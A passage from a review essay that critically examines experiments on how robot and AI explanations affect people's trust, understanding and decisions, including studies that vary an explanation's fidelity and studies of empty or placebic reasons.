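| Feeling of understanding it (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
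| Right recommendations followed (estimate) | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Wrong recommendations followed (estimate) | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |

Explanations that gave either a confidence figure or three sensor readings improved trust, mission outcomes, decisions and participants' sense that they understood the robot. The two types did not differ significantly. Explanations with only two sensor readings did not help. Wang and colleagues explain that participants who suspected the camera was wrong could not tell from these whether gunmen were inside, whereas the third sensor, a microphone, gave them a second source of evidence.

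The explanations had no significant effect on how often participants followed the robot. This seems odd until one separates good advice from bad. There are only two options for each building, so a correct decision means either following a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, f the share that participants followed and c the share of correct decisions, then:

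Wrong recommendations followed, as a share of all decisions = (f − c + e) ÷ 2

Without an explanation, participants follow a wrong recommendation in (0.742 − 0.719 + 0.167) ÷ 2 = 0.095 of cases, or 57 per cent of the wrong recommendations. With a confidence figure, they follow only 28 per cent of the wrong recommendations, while the share of right recommendations they follow rises from 78 to 96 per cent. The estimate assumes that every group encountered the same share of errors, which may not be exactly true. Using Gurney and colleagues' figure of 20 per cent errors changes the results by no more than four points. Either way, calibrated trust improves greatly, but the overall rate of compliance shows little of this because the two changes partly cancel out.

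The comparison has two problems. The researchers first tested the robots with no explanation and with two sensors. After the two-sensor explanation failed, they recruited new participants for the other two conditions. They also excluded people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. If the people who gave up were struggling, excluding them would make the explanations look better than they were. But of the 25 people assigned to each later condition with the faulty robot, 19 remained for the confidence figure and 18 for the three sensors. Even if everyone missing had failed every mission, the success rates would be about 74 and 67 per cent, still well above 52.

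When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference to anything measured. Participants followed it 93 per cent of the time when it gave no explanation and 88 per cent when it stated its confidence. That gap may be due to chance, but low confidence figures could also have sometimes put people off correct advice.

### Feeling that one understands

Participants who saw only a confidence figure agreed fairly strongly that they understood the robot's decision-making. Wang and colleagues call this concerning because the figure revealed nothing about the robot's inner workings. Participants could not have learned from it that the camera needed repair. Someone could have worked that out by comparing the sensor readings with what was inside the building, but the researchers did not test whether participants in either group knew about the fault.

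The question about understanding may partly have measured how well the robot worked. Participants rated their understanding at 5.98 with the reliable robot and 4.70 with the faulty one, although both came with the same kinds of explanation.

Ratings of trust have a similar problem. In the data Gurney and colleagues analysed, the sensor readings were scripted, so people with the same version of the robot received the same advice. Among 199 participants, those who made more correct choices rated the robot's benevolence and integrity higher, even after the researchers allowed for the version of the robot and how often people followed its advice. An extra ten percentage points of correct choices went with ratings about 0.3 points higher for benevolence and 0.2 points higher for integrity, on seven-point scales. The researchers found no clear effect on ratings of ability, but only 78 people had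 answered all the ability questions.

Gurney and colleagues think people credited the robot with the results of their own decisions. Participants who chose well may also have understood the robot better, which would make their higher ratings more justified. But if success raises ratings, an explanation that improves decisions will increase trust partly by improving results, whatever people think of the explanation.

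They also describe an experiment with a robot that learned as it went through 45 buildings. Its explanations came from a decision tree representing its current policy. Telling people which reading had led to the robot's verdict did not improve their decisions. They made better decisions, and followed the robot's advice more often, when it also told them what it had learned from its latest result and whether it would give the same advice again. As with the faulty camera, a true explanation of a verdict helped only when it included information people could use to decide what to do.

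Surveys can also miss changes in trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (2020), Rosenthal and Carter had people supervise a robot while doing another task, and measured their trust by their behaviour. Explaining the robot's behaviour affected trust at first, but the effect faded over repeated trials. Participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes.

### Opening medicine bottles

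The scout's explanations described what it had detected or how sure it was. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) displayed the workings of two parts of a robot and compared them with what each part contributed to the robot's performance. The robot learned to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors.

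The robot's symbolic planner uses a grammar of the task to determine which action (grasp, push, twist or pull) can come next. Its haptic model predicts the next action from the forces on the gripper. A combined planner picks the action that is most likely given both. The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times with each of the three systems. The combined planner succeeded significantly more often than either the symbolic planner or the haptic model alone, and those two did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.72).

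The researchers then divided 150 psychology students into five groups. All of them watched the same two videos, one of a success and one of a failure. Three groups also saw a live panel showing the symbolic planner's steps, the forces on the gripper, or both. The robot's models generated these panels. Another group read a short summary at the end of each video, for example that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times. The researchers wrote these summaries themselves from the robot's action plan.

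Students rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without explanations and predicted each next action from eight options. Random guessing would score 12.5 per cent on this test of simulatability. The averages are in the *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019).

| What students saw besides the video | Trust (0 to 100) | Correct predictions |
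|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Symbolic and haptic panels | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Symbolic panel | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Haptic panel | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The symbolic panel, alone or with the haptic panel, produced significantly more trust than either the written summary or no explanation. The haptic panel alone did not significantly raise trust. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the explanations that build the most trust need not correspond to the components that contribute most to the robot's performance. They note that the haptic model was important for the most complicated cap, which the robot had to pinch in the right places.

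This conclusion goes further than the data support. The two components performed about equally well overall, so neither clearly contributed more. The difference in trust between the symbolic and haptic panels (81.9 against 75.7) was also not significant. A safer conclusion is that the forces mattered a good deal to the robot's performance, but displaying them did little to help viewers.

The symbolic panel also shows how easily people can overlook a missing cause. The researchers do not state which system controlled the robot in the videos. If it was the combined planner, the symbolic panel left out the forces that helped determine each action. Yet students trusted the robot almost exactly as much, and predicted its actions almost exactly as well, as they did with the full explanation. The order of the actions was probably enough for their predictions.

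The group with the written summary is the most useful for judging satisfaction-type measures, because it had the lowest average trust but predicted the robot's actions significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.036). A designer who relied on trust ratings would have rejected an explanation that helped people predict what the robot would do. The summaries were also shorter and came after the action rather than during it, so this result doesn't show that diagrams are better than words. It's also unclear whether more trust was better, because all five groups had seen one success and one failure, and the researchers didn't compare the ratings with how often the robot opened that bottle.

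### Working out what went wrong

People often want an explanation because something has failed. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, showed each participant videos of a simulated inspection robot at a gas station, covering two successful missions and five failures. After each video, participants chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. At the end, they completed a trust questionnaire. The researchers analysed 238 sets of responses.

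Each participant received one of five styles of explanation. When the battery was low, the control group read only that the robot's goal had been to get from one point to another. The other styles, and how they compared with that control, were:

| Style | Content when the battery is low | Correct identification | Confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | It could not follow its planned path | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
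| Action and context | It could not find a way because it was low on power | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Action and history | It set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue | No significant difference | Higher | No significant difference |
| Action, history and context | It set off, then stopped because it was low on power | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Unsurprisingly, people who read that the robot was low on power were better at choosing the right fault from a list. In the third row, participants read a history without a cause, which mostly repeated what they had just watched. They became more confident, although their answers were slightly less accurate on average, though not significantly so. Robb and colleagues warn that such misplaced confidence could have serious consequences in real operations.

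Trust scores did not differ significantly between the history that left people wrongly confident and the shorter explanation that gave the cause, so the trust questionnaire would not have revealed the misplaced confidence. Robb and colleagues also claim that explanations help rebuild trust after an error, but they measured trust only once, after all the failures, so they could not have observed it recovering.

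The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. Because they had also created the faults, they knew the cause of each failure and could state it correctly. A handwritten explanation can therefore be faithful, and generating one automatically doesn't guarantee that it will include the cause. The experiment doesn't show that a real robot could diagnose its own low battery, or that it would give the right cause when several things had gone wrong at once.

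### Beliefs, goals and restated actions

In everyday life, people explain what someone did by what that person believed or wanted. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, compared these kinds of explanation for a household robot's actions. A robot that has prepared a meal can cite a belief (that it was nearly mealtime), a goal, or both, or it can just restate that it has prepared a meal.

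They asked 468 people in the United Kingdom to read descriptions of 28 robot actions, each followed by the question of why the robot did it and one of these answers. Participants rated how useful each answer was for understanding the action, from 1 to 7. Each person saw seven answers of each kind, so the total for each kind could range from 7 to 49.

| Explanation | Median total | Per answer |
|---|---|---|
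| Belief and goal | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal | 36 | 5.1 |
| Restated action | 20 | 2.9 |

All the differences were significant except the one between beliefs and goals. About 64 per cent of participants rated the combined explanations highest or tied for highest. The researchers had preregistered this prediction, which makes the result more credible.

Explanations that only restated the robot's action did much worse here than the action-declaring robot did among people without an AI background in the study by Ehsan and colleagues. The difference may be due to the question being asked. A robot that announces "I will move right" as it moves gives viewers something to check, but telling someone who asks why the robot prepared a meal only that it prepared one doesn't answer their question.

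The combined explanations may have done better partly because they contained more information. Winikoff and Sidorenko's survey in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (2023) also found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short. Participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included "valuings", meaning what the agent considers important.

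Explanations of this kind can be accurate, even though they sound like rationalisations. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, an agent stores its beliefs and goals and uses them to choose its actions. If a robot built this way reports the belief and goal it used, it gives a human-like reason that is also the cause of its action. The boulder robot could not do this because it had only a table of values.

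Kopecka and colleagues, however, based their study on an imaginary robot. They drew up a tree of its goals, beliefs and actions and took the explanations from that tree. The explanations matched a design on paper, and participants could not check them against any behaviour.

Kopecka and colleagues asked people only whether they found an explanation useful, and the answers partly reflected how they felt about the robot. People with a more positive attitude towards it gave higher ratings to every kind of explanation, including those that restated its actions. When the researchers subtracted each person's score for restated actions from their other scores, the link with attitude disappeared. Explanations based on beliefs then scored significantly higher than those based on goals, so the order of preference depended somewhat on how the researchers accounted for people's attitude towards the robot.

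### A robot with leftover cookies

A human-like reason can also fail because it comes from a robot. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, asked Americans to imagine that a stranger or a small humanoid robot offered them a cookie. The speaker always gave the same reason, that some cookies were left over from having food with friends. In half the scenarios, the speaker also offered two dollars to anyone who ate one. The researchers analysed 292 responses.

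Participants rated the plausibility of eating cookies with friends at 5.45 out of 7 for the person and 2.75 for the robot. The less plausible they found it, the less they trusted the speaker, the more they suspected bad intentions and the less likely they were to accept the cookie. This is a risk for any rationalising policy, since some human reasons make no sense for a machine. Participants could notice the problem because they knew that robots don't eat. That knowledge would not have helped them notice a false but ordinary reason, such as a boulder in the way.

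Lebrun and colleagues wrote the scenario themselves, and no robot made a decision that the justification could have described correctly or incorrectly. They also say that implausibility reduces trust, but their design cannot establish this. They measured plausibility but did not vary it separately from the speaker, and they asked about it only after participants had decided whether to eat the cookie. People who already distrusted robots may have judged the story more harshly, or found fault with it to justify refusing the cookie.

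The effect also looks less straightforward when the two speakers are compared. Although the robot's story was much less plausible, participants rated the robot no lower than the person on moral trustworthiness and considered it more competent and reliable. With plausibility held constant, they were also more willing to accept a cookie from the robot. Lebrun and colleagues recommend that future studies have the same speaker give reasons of high and low plausibility, to separate the effect of the story from people's expectations of the speaker.

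## Experiments that vary how accurate the explanation is

None of the robot studies kept the form of an explanation the same and changed only its causal fidelity. Researchers can do this only if they know what caused each decision, so they tend to use very simple systems or made-up ones. Such experiments used to be rare. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review of user studies, found that almost none had examined the effect of fidelity.

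### Simplifying a music recommender

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). They divided fidelity into soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system.

Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight songs that a program had picked for them, and read explanations on paper. The program found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, which made predictions from features such as loudness and tempo. The more accurate explanation showed four of these trees. The less accurate one showed a single rule that used one feature and listed the others as unused. The researchers had trained this rule to imitate the 100 trees.

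Two of the four groups received equally complete explanations that differed only in soundness. The three lowest trust scores in the study came from people who received the unsound version. Most people who received the sound version correctly judged it accurate and complete.

Those who distrusted their explanations still learned something from them. The group with complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average score for understanding the program, and was the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort. People with sound but incomplete explanations trusted them more, but were among the worst at describing how the program worked. Each group had only four or five members, so these results are better read as observations of individuals than as measurements of an effect.

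Less complete explanations may appeal to people because they are comfortable to read. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, users preferred summaries for this reason, although the summaries were not necessarily adequate. Detailed explanations that users could open step by step conveyed more information without feeling much more demanding.

### Moving the highlight

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied fidelity much more precisely, at four fixed levels. They showed 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, a series of jagged curves and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each one. Each curve had 200 points and was mostly random, but the researchers had added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) that was 30 points wide. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added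 one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap over the curve indicated which part had mattered most to the AI.

The researchers presented their own labels as the decisions of an AI that didn't exist, so they knew exactly why each curve belonged to its class. With a real network, they could only have estimated the reasons.

The researchers made an explanation less correct by sliding the highlight sideways. At 100 per cent correctness, the highlight covered the whole peak or valley. At 85 per cent, 15 per cent of the highlight fell on an irrelevant stretch next to the peak or valley. At 70 per cent, it covered 21 of the 30 important points, and at 55 per cent only 16 or 17. The heatmaps looked equally sharp and noisy at every level, and each participant saw only one level.

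Even a fully correct heatmap showed participants only where to look. They still had to work out that a peak in the highlighted area meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's decision after each answer, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback. This tests simulatability, and someone guessing at random would get about half the answers right.

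| Correctness of the heatmap | Average correct predictions | Standard deviation | Described the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Participants predicted significantly worse at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100 per cent, and significantly worse at 70 than at 85 per cent. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with both a loss of almost 15 points and no loss.

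Individual scores suggest that lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out what the AI was doing. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, and many of the others did little better than chance. With 70 or 55 per cent correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. If people tossed a coin for each answer, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so the scores in these two groups are close to what guessing would produce.

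Baer and colleagues interpret the results as showing a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which the explanations are no longer useful and making them worse changes little. This may be right, but the flat part of the curve is weak evidence for it. At 70 per cent, participants were only 4.4 points above chance. The researchers could rule out a further drop of ten points at 55 per cent, but such a drop would have put participants clearly below chance. An easier task, in which people with a 70 per cent correct heatmap still scored well above chance, might have shown a steady decline.

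There was also no group without a heatmap, so we can't tell whether the displaced highlights drew people's attention away from the right place or were just useless.

Even with fully correct heatmaps, more than half of the people failed to reach 16 correct answers. Of the 23 who did reach it, only 12 could describe the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without grasping the rule, or grasped the rule without being able to put it into words.

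### What a rating reveals about one user

After the test, participants rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heatmaps were 70 per cent correct, 40 per cent still agreed, and when they were 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent did.

These ratings did fall as the explanations became less correct. But in the group at 70 per cent correctness, 40 per cent, or 20 people, believed that they understood the AI, and only four people could describe the pattern. At least 16 participants therefore believed that they understood the AI but could not describe the pattern. At 55 per cent correctness, about 18 people believed that they understood it and two could describe the pattern.

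Baer and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher ratings predicted better. They used rank correlations, which are 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. When the explanations were fully correct, the correlations between the five ratings and prediction accuracy ranged from .28 to .43. At lower levels of correctness, most were close to zero.

A correlation of .43 sounds respectable, but it is of little help to a designer who wants to know whether a particular user has understood. Suppose the designer picks two users at random and bets that the one with the higher rating predicts the AI better. If ratings and scores both followed a bell curve, which these do only loosely, the chance of winning would be roughly:

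P(right) = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With r = .43 this gives 64 per cent, and with r = .28 it gives 59 per cent. A coin would give 50.

The designer could also try to guess one user's score. Without a rating, the best guess is the group average of 69 per cent, and the typical error is the standard deviation of 23.7 points. Treating .43 as an ordinary correlation, knowing the rating reduces this to:

23.7 × √(1 − 0.43²) ≈ 21.4 points

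Out of 20 questions, the typical error goes from 4.7 to 4.3.

The ratings are probably even less informative about users who have misunderstood, the group a designer would most want to find. Among the 28 people with perfect heatmaps who got fewer than 16 answers right, the correlations ranged from −.15 to .10. The researchers advise caution about this result because they split the group by its own scores and both halves were small.

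Averages over many users are more informative because individual differences partly cancel out. A designer who compared average ratings would have correctly preferred the fully correct heatmaps to those at 70 per cent. But with about 50 people in each group, the gap between 59 and 40 per cent is only about twice its standard error. The heatmaps also looked alike, so there was no attractive wording to push the ratings the other way.

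### Random words and trust

Fidelity affects trust less predictably. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked 327 people to imagine managing a company's social media page and having to spot offensive tweets. Participants first judged 15 tweets alone, then judged the same tweets with a classifier's label beside each. The researchers analysed the 286 valid responses.

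The researchers used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97, 76 and 3 per cent. Each came with no explanation, with highlights on the four words that had most influenced its verdict, or with highlights on four random words. To check the highlights' fidelity, the researchers gave each classifier only the highlighted words. The classifiers reached their original verdict 97 to 100 per cent of the time from the most influential words and 72 to 77 per cent of the time from the random words, so even the random highlights often included something relevant.

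Participants then completed a trust questionnaire, with these average scores out of 5:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanation's fidelity did. People trusted the classifier more with faithful highlights than with random ones only when it was 76 per cent accurate. Neither kind of highlight raised trust in the worst classifier. Both lowered trust in the best one. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect human-like reasoning, and that even a faithful list of words can disappoint them because it reflects statistical patterns.

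The 3 per cent classifier was the same type of network as the best one, trained with the labels reversed. In principle it was just as predictable, since anyone could take its verdict and assume the opposite. But participants rated its predictability at about 2 out of 5, compared with about 3 for the accurate classifier. They seem to have based their ratings partly on how often the classifier agreed with them.

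Participants' behaviour also differed from what they reported. When the best classifier was wrong about a tweet that a participant had judged correctly, the participant switched to the wrong answer in 36 per cent of cases with faithful highlights, 17 per cent with random ones and 6 per cent with none. People therefore followed the classifier into error least often when it had no highlights, although they said they trusted that version most. Faithful highlights did not protect them from its mistakes, and may have made a wrong verdict more persuasive. But the classifier was wrong so rarely that each participant had only about one opportunity to follow a mistake, so the percentages depend on a handful of people in each group. The researchers call this measure ambiguous.

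Their study found that explanations never raised reported trust, but *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that they can. In this study of 213 participants, visual, rule-based and written explanations of an optimisation program all increased trust, with no significant difference between them. Ratings of understanding and predictability did not show the same increase. The study did not vary fidelity, so it can't show whether false explanations would have raised trust as much.

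### Doctors who know what to look for

People with relevant knowledge can check whether an explanation agrees with what they know. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tried to separate this agreement from the explanation's faithfulness to the model. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on whether to adopt various image classifiers.

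One task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which the doctors had learned to do and the students had not. Two other tasks used butterflies, so that the researchers could create experts by teaching some participants what to look for. For each image, participants saw a highlighted region and a faithfulness score. The region was either medically relevant or irrelevant, and the score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The researchers invented the classifiers, highlights and scores, and told participants that every classifier was 97 per cent accurate.

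Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). The table gives the average differences for the X-rays.

| Comparison | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant rather than irrelevant region, high faithfulness score | 0.23 | 1.81 |
| Relevant rather than irrelevant region, low faithfulness score | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| High rather than low faithfulness score, relevant region | 0.32 | 0.82 |
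| High rather than low faithfulness score, irrelevant region | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Doctors strongly favoured classifiers whose heatmaps highlighted the right part of the lung. One wrote that the heatmaps mattered more "than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores. A student relied on the score instead, explaining, "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

Han and colleagues conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness and experts base theirs on agreement with what they know. The claim about experts is well supported, although the doctors may also have given some weight to the score when the region was relevant (p = 0.0026, just short of significance after correction for the study's 36 tests). The claim about lay people is weaker. The students' answers on the X-rays did not depend significantly on either factor. Only one of the study's four comparisons for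 lay people showed a significant effect of faithfulness, and those lay people were doctors judging butterflies. That result suggests that what people know about the task matters more than what kind of person they are.

In a clinic, explanations don't usually come with a reliable faithfulness score. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested more realistic explanations with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The advice came alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct.

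The researchers point out that this differs from causal fidelity. An explanation may describe a real shadow on the lung that did not influence the AI. The network that wrote the explanations had learned from radiologists' reports, so it produced the kind of reason a radiologist would give, rather like the rationalising robots.

Participants ranked the written explanations highest on average and the heatmaps alone lowest. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17 per cent less accurate than the AI with written explanations, though the two were equally accurate. But when the AI was wrong, people with written explanations made the correct decision less often than people with heatmaps (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 percentage points). These differences cancelled out across all cases, because the readiness to agree with the AI that hurt participants when it was wrong could help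 them when it was right.

Kayser and colleagues found that clinically correct explanations helped people when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. Participants were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with a wrong diagnosis when it came with a relatively accurate written explanation than when it came with none. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and an explanation that radiologists had rated highly misled people into agreeing. The study used cases selected from a real model's output, whereas the heatmap experiment altered otherwise identical explanations. Because the model's wrong diagnoses tended to come with less accurate explanations, Kayser and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effects of the two.

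### When people can notice an unfaithful explanation

Unfaithful explanations are easiest to notice when they clash with something on the screen. Random words highlighted in a tweet often look odd, and viewers of the Frogger videos complained about rationales that mentioned objects they couldn't see. Unfaithful explanations were harder to notice in the experiment with the curves, because the stretch next to an important peak looked just as likely to matter as the peak itself.

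Some people are misled even when the clash is visible. Baer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which plainly wrong explanations made people less accurate at classifying birds or architectural styles and at solving logic puzzles. In the bird study, this was particularly true of non-experts. People can also lose trust without good reason. With the 97 per cent accurate tweet classifier, faithful highlights lowered reported trust as much as random ones did, so participants seem to have been reacting to how sensible the highlighted words looked.

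People can notice a problem after several explanations that they would miss in just one. One listener who received the one-feature explanations of the music program noticed that loudness kept coming up: "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that." But the listeners couldn't tell whether the explanations were inaccurate or incomplete. When Kulesza and colleagues asked about accuracy and completeness separately, people gave almost the same answer to both questions. Those who received complete but inaccurate explanations even rated them as slightly more accurate than complete.

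Spending more time with a system may not be enough to understand it either. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes an earlier study in which people used a music recommender for five days. Those given a fuller introduction to how it worked quickly formed an accurate picture of it, while the others still had not by the end. People whose understanding improved more also tended to end up more satisfied with the recommendations. This is some evidence that satisfaction can follow from understanding, although the 2013 study found a slight relationship in the opposite direction.

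Participants in the curve experiment received feedback after each of the 20 practice rounds. The group shown fully correct heatmaps averaged clearly above chance by the seventh round, but the other groups never did. Someone who keeps guessing wrong has reason to suspect a problem, but can't tell from the feedback whether the heatmap is misplaced or they are misreading it.

Expertise helps people notice when an explanation is wrong about the world, but that explanation may still be right about the system. Suppose an X-ray classifier has learned to recognise pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the image. A doctor would rightly object to a faithful heatmap, which would highlight the label, but would probably accept an unfaithful one that highlighted the lung. Baer and colleagues could not test this because their simulated AI always used the right feature, so an explanation that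 was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. They recommend varying these two kinds of correctness separately.

### Failing to notice and preferring

Users who can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one should rate the two about equally, so their satisfaction can't be used to judge fidelity. The problem is worse if users prefer the unfaithful explanation, because a designer who tries to maximise satisfaction will then make explanations less faithful.

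These experiments mostly found that people were poor at noticing when an explanation was unfaithful to the model. In the curve experiment, people rated the correct heatmaps modestly higher on average. In the tweet experiment, people reported more trust in the classifier when the highlights were faithful in one case out of three, with no clear difference in the other two. The music listeners distrusted the unsound explanations. People did not significantly prefer an explanation because it was less faithful in any of these studies. But the researchers hadn't tried to make the unfaithful explanations attractive. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test explanations that look meaningful to people but misrepresent the classifier.

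The doctors judging X-rays came closest to showing such a preference. On a scale spanning four points, they were about one point more favourable to a classifier when its explanation showed a relevant region but had a low faithfulness score than when it showed an irrelevant region but had a high score. Han and colleagues did not compare these two cases directly, but the difference follows from the averages they report (1.81 − 0.82 ≈ 1.0). The same calculation for the students gives a difference of about −0.1.

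However, the doctors were deciding whether to recommend a classifier, and it is sensible to reject one when a faithful explanation shows that it relied on the wrong part of the lung. Their mistake was to give weight to the highlighted region when the explanation was unfaithful. With a faithfulness score of 0.05, the region is almost no evidence of what the classifier relied on, so its medical relevance should have made hardly any difference, but it made a difference of 1.11 points.

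## Experiments with empty and deceptive explanations

Other researchers have tried to win people over, either with explanations that contain no information or with false ones that sound convincing. The idea that an empty explanation might work is older than explainable AI and comes from an experiment at a photocopier.

### "Because I have to make copies"

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked each of them to let the experimenter go first. Some people heard only the request, and others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which the researchers called "placebic". The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter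 had more.

| Favour | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with the empty reason | Agreed with the real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

People seemed to follow a script in which any reason was good enough when the favour was small, but the empty reason worked no better than none when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people start to consider a reason's content once agreeing takes some effort.

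Many later accounts report only the result for small favours. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) criticises a business book and an economics article for this, and also notes how little data there was. The success of the empty reason depends on a difference of five people (14 against 9), a gap of 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. The evidence that the effect disappears for large favours is weaker still, because the difference between the two effects is also 33 points but has a standard error of 19.

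In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes repeated parts of the experiment and got a different result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular one that any reason will do. No one asked the people at the copier whether they found the reason satisfying, and someone can let a stranger go first without thinking much of the excuse.

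### Empty reasons in a nutrition app

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to recommender systems. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten used an app that gave no explanations. Ten received placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the algorithm used the details to calculate calorie and nutritional needs, and saw how certain its recommendations were.

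Nine of the ten people given placebic explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did all ten given real explanations but only two of those given none. Eight people in the placebic group felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six in the real-explanation group. However, four of those six agreed strongly, while nobody in the placebic group did.

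For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Three others in the placebic group were not persuaded, and said they had too little information to overrule the mother's tastes. The app had told this group that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The mention of the algorithm adds nothing, but the explanation was not completely empty, because it promised the best result, and that promise may have persuaded people to choose the salad.

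With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues described their results but did not test them statistically. Their app also had no algorithm behind it, so the "real" explanations, though more informative than the placebic ones, described a process that did not exist. The study therefore can't show whether people value a true account of a system.

Empty or weak explanations have failed in other experiments. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, describe one experiment in which placebic explanations increased trust in a decision and another in which they made a moderator seem less biased, but in both cases only if people thought the explanations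 came from a human. In a third experiment, though, placebic explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier.

### When to claim a pension

Shymanski and colleagues also ran a larger experiment of their own, which measured what people had learned and how satisfied they were. Americans can start drawing Social Security, the state pension, at any age from 62 to 70. If they wait, they get larger monthly payments but for fewer years. Participants read about imaginary people, single or married, and tried to pick the starting ages that would bring in the most money overall. The correct answers came from an online pension calculator.

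The researchers divided 189 people into three groups of 63. Everyone had seven and a half minutes to practise on ten cases and saw the best filing ages after each answer. One group saw only those ages, while the other two also received an explanation attributed to an "AI agent" but written by the researchers. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The informative one, which the researchers call "actionable", was that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then chose 18 filing ages in a test of ten new cases without explanations.

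| | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |
| Improvement | 11.3% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

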